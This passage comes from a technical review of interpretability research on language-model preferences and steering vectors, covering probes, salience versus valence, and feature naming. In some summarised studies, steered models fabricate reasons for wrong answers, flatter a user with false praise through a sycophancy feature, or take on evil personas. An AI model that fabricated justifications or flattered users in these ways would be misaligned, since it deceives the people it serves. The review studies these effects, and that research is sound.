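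A utility score therefore predicts choices like the ones it came from, and separate evidence is needed to show that it influences the model's behavior more widely. This is a reason to study choices that affect what the model does next, such as which of two tasks it will carry out.

### A probe for task preferences

Gilg and colleagues had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to fit a utility score to each task. The 6,000 tasks came from five collections, which included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Gemma's highest-scoring tasks included writing a comic story set in the world of the television series *Outlander*. Its lowest-scoring tasks were harmful requests, such as one about bribing employees to leak information.

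They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded the residual stream at the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply. They trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility score from this activation. No second task was present and the model had not started to answer, so the probe couldn't use which option came first or which label the model was about to say. This rules out one way of mistaking answer mass for attitude. The utility scores could still reflect salience, since the model may choose a task more often because it stands out.

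The table shows the correlation between the probe's predictions and the utility scores. To measure this on unseen topics, the researchers trained the probe on 13 topics and tested it on the fourteenth, holding out each topic in turn.

| Model | New tasks | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

Like a sentiment probe, a probe trained on a model's choices could rely on topic, for example by recognising mathematics problems if the model likes mathematics. To test how well the content of the text alone predicts the choices, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model of the kind used for search. The probes trained on the chat models' own activations did better on both seen and unseen topics, with a larger advantage on unseen ones.

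A probe on Gemma's second layer already had a correlation of about 0.6 with the utility scores. At such an early layer, much of that probably comes from descriptive features such as vocabulary and topic. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the vector is evaluative than the way its readings change when the task stays the same.

### Changing the attitude but not the task

A task about cheese has the same content whether the prompt begins "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", but its appeal to the model should change. Gilg and colleagues found that changes in the probe's score matched changes in how often the model chose the task. This also counts against the simplest salience explanation, because a probe that only tracked how prominent cheese was should give a higher score after either prompt.

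A harder version gave the model a mathematics problem about cheese. Someone who loves mathematics and hates cheese could reasonably choose or reject it, so the prompt doesn't determine the answer. Across eight subjects, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.86 with the change in choices. In another 48 conditions, the prompt set the two preferences against each other, as in "You love cheese; you find math tedious", and the correlation was 0.88, so the probe was tracking how the model had resolved the conflict.

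The researchers also wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt, with only one sentence differing within each pair. In one pair, the character was either fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them painfully dull. The researchers then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The task the edited sentence was about showed the largest gain from the negative version to the positive one in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. If the probe ignored the edited sentence, this would happen in about one of every 50 comparisons.

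This experiment also holds mention constant, but a character who is fascinated by something may have it in mind more than one who finds it dull. A third version, in which the character collects vintage postcards and the biography doesn't mention TED talks, helps separate attitude from prominence. The task should score lower for the bored character than for the postcard collector if the probe tracks attitude, and higher if it tracks prominence.

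The scores changed most under an "evil" persona who enjoys cruelty. Harmful prompts scored 4.52 lower than benign ones when Gemma was the default assistant, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The text encoder's scores didn't flip, although it was given the same persona prompt, so a description of the text wasn't enough to produce the reversal.

The reversal occurred only in Gemma, though, and only at the end of an assistant reply that the researchers had supplied. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap between harmful and benign prompts shrank but didn't change sign. At the end of the user's message, the encoder even separated harmful from benign prompts better than the preference vector did.

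### How much different personas share

Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of seven personas to test whether different personas use the same representation. These included the default assistant, the evil persona, a mathematician who dislikes creative writing, a slacker who avoids effort and a contrarian who avoids whatever most people would choose. They trained a probe on each persona and tested it on the other six.

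For every pair of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the first persona's own preferences did, with an average correlation of about 0.44. So a probe trained on the slacker carries some information about what the mathematician prefers, beyond the tastes they share. But the probes' predictions also reflected the tastes of the persona they were trained on. Among the six personas other than the assistant, predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and only 0.43 with those of the persona being tested.

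Transfer failed almost completely when Qwen was trained to be a sadist instead of being given a persona in its prompt. A probe trained on the default assistant's choices had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and a probe trained on the sadist's choices had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. Transfer was better for milder personas trained into a smaller Llama model, where the assistant's probe beat the simple prediction for all eleven.

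The paper's conference abstract described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". The October 2026 version claims only that some preference information transfers across the prompted personas, which fits the sadist result better. Anyone who trains a preference probe on an assistant should therefore test it again before using it on a very different character.

### Steering the choice

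To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma while it read two tasks. They added the vector to the activations at one task's words and subtracted it at the other's, at strengths up to 6% of the typical length of an activation at that layer. Over this range, the probability of choosing a given task went from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no comparable effect, so the result doesn't come merely from disturbing the activations.

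Steering only one of the tasks also worked, but the effect was about half as large. The vector could override a persona's preferences too. Steering the evil persona towards a benign task made it choose that task over a harmful one. This counts against the idea that the vector just makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely, since that would have pushed it towards the harmful task.

The researchers also tested how the choice reaches the output. They took the activation at the end of the user's message from a prompt with the tasks in one order and pasted it into the same prompt with the tasks in the other order. The model switched its choice in about 84% of cases. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, it still switched in 31%, so part of the stored information concerns position, as in "take the second one". When they kept the tasks and only renamed the labels from A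 and B to 1 and 2, it switched in 75%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the particular task, but a researcher who didn't balance the task order could mistake the positional part for a preference.

Steering had almost no effect on Qwen. The probability of choosing the steered task changed by 0.06 between the negative and positive doses, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, even though the Qwen probe was more accurate. Increasing the dose 40-fold didn't help. Qwen sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, which may make it harder to steer with a single vector, but the test covered only ten pairs of tasks and six layers.

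Other directions besides the vector also predict preferences. The researchers removed the vector from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. Each new probe predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as the original, but accuracy on unseen topics fell sharply after the first removal. The later directions seem to encode facts about particular topics, while the original captures something more general. Across a range of personas, however, the second direction predicted preferences nearly as well as the first, with a typical correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58 for the first.

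Although the original direction is enough to shift Gemma's choices, removing it while the model chose left 98% to 99% of them unchanged. Removing a random direction changed more of them. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions, so the model can choose without this one.

### Preference or prominence?

Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on "the salience of a task in context". Adding the vector to a task's words might make the task seem better to the model, or might make it stand out so strongly that the model chooses it.

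Models can choose an option because it stands out. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five open models to find the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and added reviews of irrelevant features such as packaging. Praise for an incorrect product raised its probability by 19.2 percentage points, and criticism of the same product raised it by 17.1. On average, changing which product the review was about moved the probability by 16.9 points, while changing criticism to praise moved it by only 2.2.

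Utility scores fitted to such choices would mostly measure which products had been mentioned. The cheese prompts show that the preference vector measures more than that, because hating cheese lowered the scores. Prompts with only one task, where no other task can draw the model's attention, also provide some evidence. Steering changed Gemma's rating of its own willingness from 0 to 12 on a ten-point scale. However, this result comes from a few examples, and the ratings outside the scale suggest that the steering was strong enough to distort the answers.

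Asking the model which task to reject, as well as which to choose, would separate the two explanations, and it can also put a number on each. Let *v* be a task's value and *s* its salience. Fitting one set of scores to the answers to "Which one will you do?" and another to the answers to "Which one will you drop?" gives

doing score = *v* + *s*, and dropping score = −*v* + *s*

so *v* is half the difference between the scores and *s* is half their sum.

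Suppose a task starts with a doing score of 0.2 and a dropping score of −0.2, so its value is 0.2 and its salience is zero. Steering then raises the doing score to 1.2. If the dropping score falls to −1.2, the value rises to 1.2 and the salience stays at zero. If the dropping score instead rises to 0.8, the value stays at 0.2 and the salience rises to 1.

This precaution has already been useful. When Tagliabue and colleagues steered a model along their pain direction, it named the same button whether they asked which was better or which was worse, so they didn't interpret its choice as a preference. Christian and colleagues describe a similar pattern in people, who were offered two holidays, one with many attractions and many drawbacks and the other unremarkable in both respects. They tended to pick the eventful holiday both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would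 cancel. A preference may therefore still exist when the salience score is high, but one question alone can't measure it.

The same design could test the probe without any steering. A prompt could draw attention to a task neutrally, such as by stating that it is the third cheese task of the day. The probe's score should stay the same if it tracks *v* and rise if it tracks *s*. Researchers would first need to check that the model understands the question about dropping, using pairs where its preference is obvious, such as a story and a scam email.

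### An axis for both liking and truth

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, built a similar direction from a model's stated judgements. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 134 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", chosen so that support and opposition were roughly balanced. They recorded the activation at the end of each prompt and used principal component analysis to find the main direction in these activations.

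That direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's stance. The next most important direction seemed to follow the strength of a judgement, whichever side the model took. The model therefore appears to represent signed and unsigned evaluation separately, a distinction that the brain studies of value and salience suggest looking for.

Steering along the main direction changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines. It also changed which word the model picked from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The neutral pairs are a useful control because a vector that only made the model more likely to produce certain words might have affected them too.

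The direction also seemed to encode truth. Lu and colleagues derived a valence axis from the model's judgements of single words and a truth axis from its judgements of claims such as "'a' comes before 'b'". Readings along the original direction correlated at 0.964 with the valence axis and 0.995 with the truth axis. They called the original direction the valence-assent axis because it combines how good something is with whether the model agrees that it is true.

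The correlation of 0.995 is less conclusive than it looks, because any two axes that clearly separate the same two groups will produce a high correlation. Suppose true statements are centered at (10, 10) in a two-dimensional space and false ones at (−10, −10), with random variation of variance 1 in each coordinate. Readings along the two coordinates have a correlation of 100/101, or 0.99, even though the coordinates are at right angles.

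Steering gives stronger evidence of a connection, because a direction built from opinions about public issues could change answers to factual questions. When Lu and colleagues used it to push the activations towards a wrong answer, the model often invented reasons to support that answer. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that "i" comes before "h".

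One possible reason is that all of these tasks require the model to endorse or reject something. It supports a policy, calls a word positive, or says that a claim is right. The shared direction might represent endorsement, whether the model is expressing liking or judging truth. In smaller models, the axis agreed better with the model's own answers than with the correct ones, which fits this explanation. Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little influence on questions that require no stance, such as 3 + 8.

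The connection may also come from the training text. Lu and colleagues suspect that models learn it from regularities linking truth, value and agreement in human language, and that later training to make models helpful strengthens it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with most of the training examples. If widely approved opinions also match what most texts say, a single direction for "what people usually write" could cover both truth and approval, and part of the axis would then be a form of salience. This is speculation, but it would explain why a truth direction and a liking direction are hard to separate.

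*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showing that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, because truth occupies two dimensions. An axis built from claims that one letter comes before another may therefore mix truth with affirmative wording.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying truth and goodness independently:

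| Statement | Truth | Outcome described |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines prevent measles | true | good |
| Smoking causes cancer | true | bad |
| Smoking prevents cancer | false | good |
| Vaccines cause measles | false | bad |

A truth direction should group the first two statements together, and a valence direction should group "Smoking prevents cancer" with "Vaccines prevent measles". One way to test for endorsement is to ask "Is this false?", so that the model has to say yes to the false statements. A direction that represents saying yes should then reverse, while the truth and valence directions should not.

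The preference vector also behaves somewhat like an endorsement direction. Gilg and colleagues trained it only on task choices, but in Gemma, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher on it than false ones. When the prompt told Gemma to play a compulsive liar, the difference became −1.84. Gemma reliably answered questions about these facts correctly in its default role, so the reversal more likely reflects what a liar would endorse than a loss of knowledge.

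### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

A conversation can gradually create a persona without an explicit prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how this affects a probe. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes–no questions with both possible answers and trained a probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No" to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. Their summary measure, the margin, is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the other answer, summed over all the questions.

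If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other answer scores −1, the margin is 3. If the scores later become −1 and 1.5, the margin is −2.5, and the probe classifies the wrong answer as the factual one.

This happened after a few exchanges in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave false answers. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way. The original probe had apparently learned which answer was appropriate in the conversation, which is normally the true or ethical one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new factuality probe that included opposite-day examples, so that its output would not depend on this instruction.

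The new probe also failed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe still worked for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but its margin became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

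Several comparisons suggest that the role mattered more than the subject. When the model played both sides of an argument about machine consciousness, the readings swung as it switched sides. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect, although its subject was similar. Replaying a script that Gemma hadn't written also produced the effect. The effect was strong in the 27-billion-parameter model and somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter one, while the smallest model, with 4 billion, showed little change.

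Such a reversal is a failure in a probe meant to detect facts, because the facts haven't changed, but it may be a success in a preference probe, since a character's preferences can change. Researchers can tell which it is by measuring the model's choices again at the same point in the conversation. If the choices have reversed along with the score, the direction still measures preference and the model's evaluation has changed. If only the score has reversed, the direction no longer measures preference in that context. The results with the cheese prompts and the evil persona are convincing largely because Gilg and colleagues measured choices under each prompt instead of assuming that the assistant's preferences still applied.

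Steering needs the same check. Lampinen and colleagues made a separate vector that, with no prior conversation, pushed the model towards answering "Yes". After the chakra conversation, it pushed the model towards "No" on the questions about chakras, but in the conversation about consciousness it kept its original effect. A preference vector that makes a task more attractive at the start of a conversation might therefore make it less attractive later, and its effect in one long conversation might not carry over to another.

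## Steering a model to mention a concept and steering it to favour one

A steering vector can make a model mention a concept more often without making the model favour it any more. The two effects are easy to confuse because a model that brings up the same bridge in every conversation seems fond of it.

### A bridge in every answer

The best-known steering experiment is a clear case of salience. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) broke down the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. The largest version had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active at any token on average. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

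The researchers then held this feature at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic also let the public talk to a steered version for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when users asked this version how to spend $10, it suggested driving over the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge in the fog.

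These answers are warm about the bridge, but a request for a recommendation or a love story calls for warmth towards whatever the answer features. Anthropic's examples don't include a question about something bad, such as the worst way to spend $10 or the ugliest structure in San Francisco. Such a question would help to distinguish mentioning the bridge from liking it.

When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist rants and attacks on itself for having written them. Both are about hatred, but they take opposite attitudes to it. A vector that made the model favour hatred should have produced only the rants. The researchers thought the self-criticism might reflect a conflict with the model's training to resist such output. If so, the steering made the model write about hatred without removing its disapproval.

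Some later research explicitly aims to make a model mention a concept. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) define concept steering as following an instruction while working a given concept into the reply, such as terms related to apple trees. Steering in the opposite direction succeeds if the reply leaves the concept out. Negative steering therefore means that the model avoids mentioning apple trees, not that it dislikes them.

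### How mention grows with the dose

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what the dose does in a simplified language model. Their vector is the average activation on texts about a concept minus the average on other texts. In this model, steering with dose α changes the probability of a next word *z* from *p*(*z*) to

*p*_α(*z*) = *p*(*z*) e^(α*M*(*z*)) / (the sum of the same expression over all words)

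where *M*(*z*) is the average log probability of the word after the concept texts minus its average after the other texts. Suppose *M* is 2 for "bridge", 1 for "toll" and 0 for every other word. The table shows what happens if "bridge" starts with a probability of 1% and "toll" with 4%.

| Dose | "bridge" | "toll" | Both together | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
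| 1 | 6.5% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 30.5% | 16.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| 3 | 69.7% | 13.9% | 83.6% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 6.6% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

As the steering dose increases, the probability of "toll" rises, then falls as "bridge" replaces it. The total probability of the concept's words follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found both patterns in eleven real models. To measure how often a concept appeared, they generated 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every dose and had another model judge whether each reply contained the concept. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but in some cases punctuation marks displaced the concept's words and broke the pattern.

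In the simplified model, *M*(*z*) doesn't depend on the question. A dose of 2 multiplies the odds of "bridge" against an unrelated word by e⁴, or about 55, whether the question is about the loveliest thing in the city or the ugliest. Steering of this kind can make a word more likely, but it can't raise the word's odds for one question and lower them for the opposite one.

A real transformer is less limited, because its later layers can combine the added vector with the question. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the dose grows very large, a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt. A test of whether the model favours a concept therefore has to use moderate doses, at which the model still answers "best" and "worst" questions differently.

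The words that very large doses promote also relate more to the topic than to approval of it. For an "evil" vector, they included "horrifying", "terror" and "murderous", which people use to condemn evil at least as often as to celebrate it. For a "lying" vector, they included "truth".

### The shared and specific parts of a vector

Researchers often build a steering vector by subtracting a model's activations on neutral prompts from its activations on prompts that ask for something specific. Suppose one set of prompts asks the model to praise a bridge, and the neutral set asks it to write about any topic. The difference will contain a favourable stance, but also the topic of bridges and the request for an opinion, and steering with the vector adds all three at once.

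A second vector, built from prompts that ask the model to criticise the same bridge, makes it possible to measure the mixture. Call the praise vector *v*₁ and the criticism vector *v*₂. They can always be written as

*v*₁ = *s* + *d* and *v*₂ = *s* − *d*

where *s* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2 is what they share and *d* = (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/2 is what separates them. The topic and the request for an opinion go into *s*, and the difference between praise and criticism goes into *d*. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is *c*, then

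|*s*|² = (1 + *c*)/2 and |*d*|² = (1 − *c*)/2

With a cosine of 0.875, *s* has 93.75% of the squared length and *d* has 6.25%, so *d* is a quarter as long as the whole vector. In two dimensions, with topic first and stance second, the vectors would be about (0.97, 0.25) and (0.97, −0.25). Adding the "praise" vector would move the model nearly four times as far towards talking about bridges as towards approving of them.

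### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (2026) built a test on this idea in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They used two moral theories. In Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on the rule behind it, while in act utilitarianism it depends on how much the act improves people's welfare. The two theories can reach the same verdict for different reasons. For example, a Kantian won't lie to a friend because that treats the friend merely as a means, while a utilitarian may refuse because the lie would do more harm than good.

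For each theory, the researchers recorded a model's activations when it was told to apply that theory to a moral dilemma, then subtracted its activations when it was told only to decide and give reasons. They used the difference to steer the model on new dilemmas. Another model scored every reply from 0 to 1 on how well it applied each theory, so a reply could score high on both.

Steering studies usually compare a vector with no steering or with a random vector. Suppose the average Kantian score is 0.50 without steering, 0.50 with a random vector, 0.60 with the Kantian vector and 0.58 with the utilitarian vector. The Kantian vector raises the score by 0.10, but only 0.02 of that gain is specific to Kantianism, because the utilitarian vector also raises the score by 0.08. Xu and Sun call this difference the vector's specificity, and they averaged it over the two theories.

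A small experiment could easily miss a real difference, so failing to find one proves little. Xu and Sun decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12, or about 0.083, would be too small to be useful, then checked whether the upper 95% confidence bound fell below that margin. As a positive control, they also gave the models ordinary prompts that asked for one theory or the other. If these prompts had failed to separate the theories, the vectors' failure would have been uninformative.

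| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation by prompts naming a theory | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highest upper bound for any type of vector | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Word-for-word identical replies, lower dose | 20% | 19% | 59% |
| Word-for-word identical replies, higher dose | 5% | 8% | 31% |

Prompting separated the theories almost completely, whereas the vectors hardly did. The identical replies are the most striking evidence because they don't depend on scoring. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of them differed from the unsteered reply, so the Kantian and utilitarian vectors had changed it in exactly the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered reply, so neither vector had changed it.

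The Kantian and utilitarian vectors both mainly encoded a request to reason from some ethical theory, which explains the result. The cosine between them averaged 0.85 to 0.90, so *d* made up only 5% to 8% of the squared length. The part they shared closely resembled the change in activations when Xu and Sun told the model to apply an ethical framework without saying which.

Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone behaved differently. Their cosines were between 0.2 and 0.5, so *d* had 25% to 40% of the squared length. At twice their natural length (the length of the average change the instruction causes), their specificity was 0.22 to 0.28, well above the margin. A steering vector can therefore pass the test, and whether it does depends on how much it has in common with its rival.

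The main experiment used small doses, at most half the natural length. If the effect follows an S-curve, these doses may fall just short of the steep part. Xu and Sun also tried stronger doses and other layers. Most pairs still failed to separate the theories, but three pairs in OLMo reached a specificity of 0.12 to 0.16. The main test used only eight dilemmas, though one kind of vector also failed on 24 more. A second judging model placed the same vectors below the margin, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first model's at only 0.22 to 0.34.

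Steering with *d* alone is an obvious remedy, but at its natural length *d* produced only about a tenth of the separation that prompting did. Scaling *d* up raised this to between a quarter and four tenths before the quality of the replies fell too far. A random vector of the natural length produced about as much separation as *d* did at that length, because almost any disturbance of that size lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one.

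### Testing for liking

The same test could separate "talk about the bridge" from "favour the bridge". A researcher would steer a model with the praise vector and then with the criticism vector, and score whether each reply mentions the bridge and, if it does, how favourable it is to the bridge, from −1 to 1. The table gives invented results for two possible cases.

| | Mentions, praise vector | Mentions, criticism vector | Stance, praise vector | Stance, criticism vector |
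|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vectors carry mostly the topic | 60% | 58% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| The vectors also carry a stance | 60% | 58% | +0.7 | −0.5 |

Suppose the unsteered model mentions the bridge in 2% of its replies, with a stance of +0.4 because people mostly write kindly about it. In both cases the praise vector would produce many kind remarks about the bridge, and counting them would seem to prove liking. The criticism vector shows that in the first case the model already wrote kindly about the bridge before steering.

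The result for tone suggests that praise and criticism will separate better than two ethical theories do. But liking, unlike general optimism, is an attitude to a particular thing, so the researcher should also ask the steered model about another landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower. If its opinion of the tower rises as much as its opinion of the bridge, the vector has made the model more complimentary in general.

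Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for sycophantic praise that seems to work this way. Templeton and colleagues held it at five times its maximum while a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, the model pointed out that the saying was old, but with steering it called the user an unmatched genius. The steering changed the model's stance, but the feature isn't specific to that saying, and steering would presumably have had the same effect with any other.

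A model can also praise something it wouldn't choose, so the praise vector would still need a test on choices between options, like the one Gilg and colleagues ran on tasks. That test should include options the model initially leaned against, since a vector can just strengthen whichever answer was already ahead.

### Less flattery, or less agreement?

Even a vector made by subtracting one opposite from the other can carry a difference the researcher didn't intend. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found this in a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks.

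The steering vector was the average activation when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about to disagree with a user minus the average when it was about to agree. Such vectors usually count as successful if they make the model agree less with users' opinions. But a vector that made the model say "no" to everything would pass that test too.

Buchan therefore wrote two opposing statements on each of 25 topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats". In separate conversations, the user stated each one as a personal opinion and asked whether the model agreed. On seven topics, the model agreed with both statements most of the time, which is good evidence of sycophancy. The model also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually disagreed with the reverse, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books. Testing only the first statement could have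 made that preference look like sycophancy.

The topics also included plain facts. Steering made the model less likely to agree that the Earth is round, that the moon landing was real and that vaccines don't cause autism. Agreement with the correct statement fell by 20% across the factual topics, so the vector was reducing agreement in general.

However, steering reduced sycophantic agreement much more than factual agreement. Buchan compared the two where both started high, at 93.2% for sycophantic agreement and 95.7% for factual. Sycophantic agreement fell by 88.9% and factual agreement by 14.3%, a gap of 74.6 percentage points. A random vector produced a gap of 7.3 points, so the larger gap isn't just the effect of disturbing the model. Sycophantic agreement may simply be shallower and easier to overturn.

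How well steering preserved agreement with correct facts depended on the prompt. The original prompt told the model to act as a friend having a casual chat. When Buchan replaced it with a neutral question, sycophantic agreement was only 5% even without steering, so there was little to correct. Yet steering at half the original dose cut agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%. With the casual prompt, the same dose cut it by only 3%.

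The model's activations for flattery and for honest agreement varied along mostly different directions, and the two sets were less alike than random halves of the same data. But the steering vector overlapped about equally with both, so this simple vector couldn't change one without the other. A probe might still be able to tell them apart in this model.

These results come from one small model and one way of building the vector. Steering had a much weaker effect on Mistral-7B, where sycophantic agreement fell only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful comparison.

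Studies of attitude face the same risk whenever they measure liking by agreement. A model steered to favour the bridge should agree more often that the bridge is beautiful and less often that it is ugly. If it agrees more often with both statements, the vector has made it readier to say "yes". The axis that Lu, Song and Wang found raises a similar concern, because it may represent endorsement in general.

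### A feature's name and its effects

Templeton and colleagues based the Golden Gate feature's name on the texts in which it was most active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on their study, warns that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because most of the time a feature is active only weakly, often on something else. Templeton and colleagues found that weaker activations of the bridge feature included other San Francisco landmarks. Setting the feature to ten times its maximum also goes beyond the evidence for its name, since no text had ever produced that value.

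A feature can be highly active yet have little effect on a model's answer, so activity can be a poor guide to importance. Templeton and colleagues gave a model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then removed features one at a time to see which affected the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, had one of the largest effects but was only the 70th most active. They chose this example partly because it worked well, so the proportions may not be typical.

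Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure whether features do what their names suggest. It covered 29 features related to social bias and politics, and tested each on multiple-choice questions about bias, political opinions and general knowledge. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 usually did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

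Steering some features had roughly the effects their names suggested. Raising the steering strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The anti-abortion feature doesn't seem to be active in texts about immigration, so its name and examples gave no reason to expect the effect on immigration answers.

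The feature with the most misleading name was one for awareness of gender bias, which was active in texts about inequality between men and women at work. Turning it up increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although someone might have done so hoping to make the model fairer. An example from Templeton and colleagues suggests why. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the model offered both "he" and "she" without steering. With the feature at five times its maximum, it used only female pronouns, then explained that nursing had historically been a female profession and that this was an example of a stereotype. Steering had made gender stereotypes more salient, and the model both followed one and commented on it.

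Turning up a feature for political neutrality increased the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. The increase could reflect growing sympathy for the anti-abortion side, but with two possible answers, a model that had no leaning or picked at random would also produce 50%.

Anthropic's measurements were noisy because they relied on ten sampled answers per question. In a smaller experiment, changing the prompt had side effects comparable to steering's, so the problem isn't unique to features. Anthropic's main explanation is that the feature names came from an automated description of the texts in which each feature was active. Such a description gives the topic but doesn't show which way the feature will push the model's answers.

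Steering can also change the style of a model's writing. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards or away from eleven behaviours, such as seeking wealth, and had another model score the replies on 15 qualities of writing. In 424 of 495 tests (86%), steering significantly changed a quality that it wasn't meant to change. Steered replies were usually more ambiguous and contradictory.

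One of the 15 qualities was evaluative language, the use of words that praise or criticise. Steering raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the model and the behaviour. This could mislead anyone who measures liking by the tone of a model's replies, since a vector for something unrelated could change the score. Adarsh and colleagues could often undo such a change with a second vector. Among the cases where evaluative language had moved from one extreme of their scale to the other, this restored the original score 93% of the time. For a study of attitude, it would be simpler to steer with a few unrelated vectors and measure how much the tone changes.

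### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it along different directions. A model's refusal may therefore not be direct evidence that it represents the request as bad.

The directions also have different effects when used for steering. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make models refuse, but didn't reverse their judgement of whether the request was harmful. Similarly, models trained to accept harmful requests still represented those requests as harmful.

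The harmfulness direction is closer to an evaluation, while the refusal direction is closer to an inclination to decline. A researcher who steered a model until it declined to discuss a bridge might conclude that it had come to dislike the bridge, when it had only become more inclined to decline. Separately asking the model whether anything is wrong with the bridge would help distinguish dislike from an inclination to decline.

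## Choices made after a hidden change of valence

Steering a model while it answers can push it towards particular words, regardless of what it represents as good. Switching the steering off before the model chooses removes that direct push. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) did this with seven open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model while it dealt with one of two made-up places, turned the steering off, and asked which place it would continue in. In the strictest version, the conversation was word for word the same with or without steering.

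### Making the valence vector

Berg and Kaiser began with short first-person passages that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about eight states. Four states were good (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four were bad (distress, frustration, weariness and dread), with 56 passages for each. For example, code compiles on the first try in a passage about absorption, and a login page keeps reloading in one about frustration. Another 96 passages were emotionally neutral.

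For each passage, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens at the model's middle layer. They then subtracted the average for the 224 bad passages from the average for the 224 good ones, which gave a difference vector. They removed from this vector the ten directions along which the neutral passages varied most, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for their emotion vectors. This removes accidental differences that also occur in neutral text, such as writing style, but leaves any difference that the neutral passages hardly show.

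A dose of 1 or −1 was the strongest at which a model still wrote coherently. Its size ranged from 15% of the typical activation length in Gemma-3-27B to 70% in Mistral-Small-24B, far above the 6% that Gilg and colleagues used to steer task choices. But Berg and Kaiser also tried weaker doses in three models, and the effect was still detectable at 1/32 of full strength. In OLMo-2-32B, the model they studied most, that is about 1% of the typical activation length.

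### Two zones and a choice

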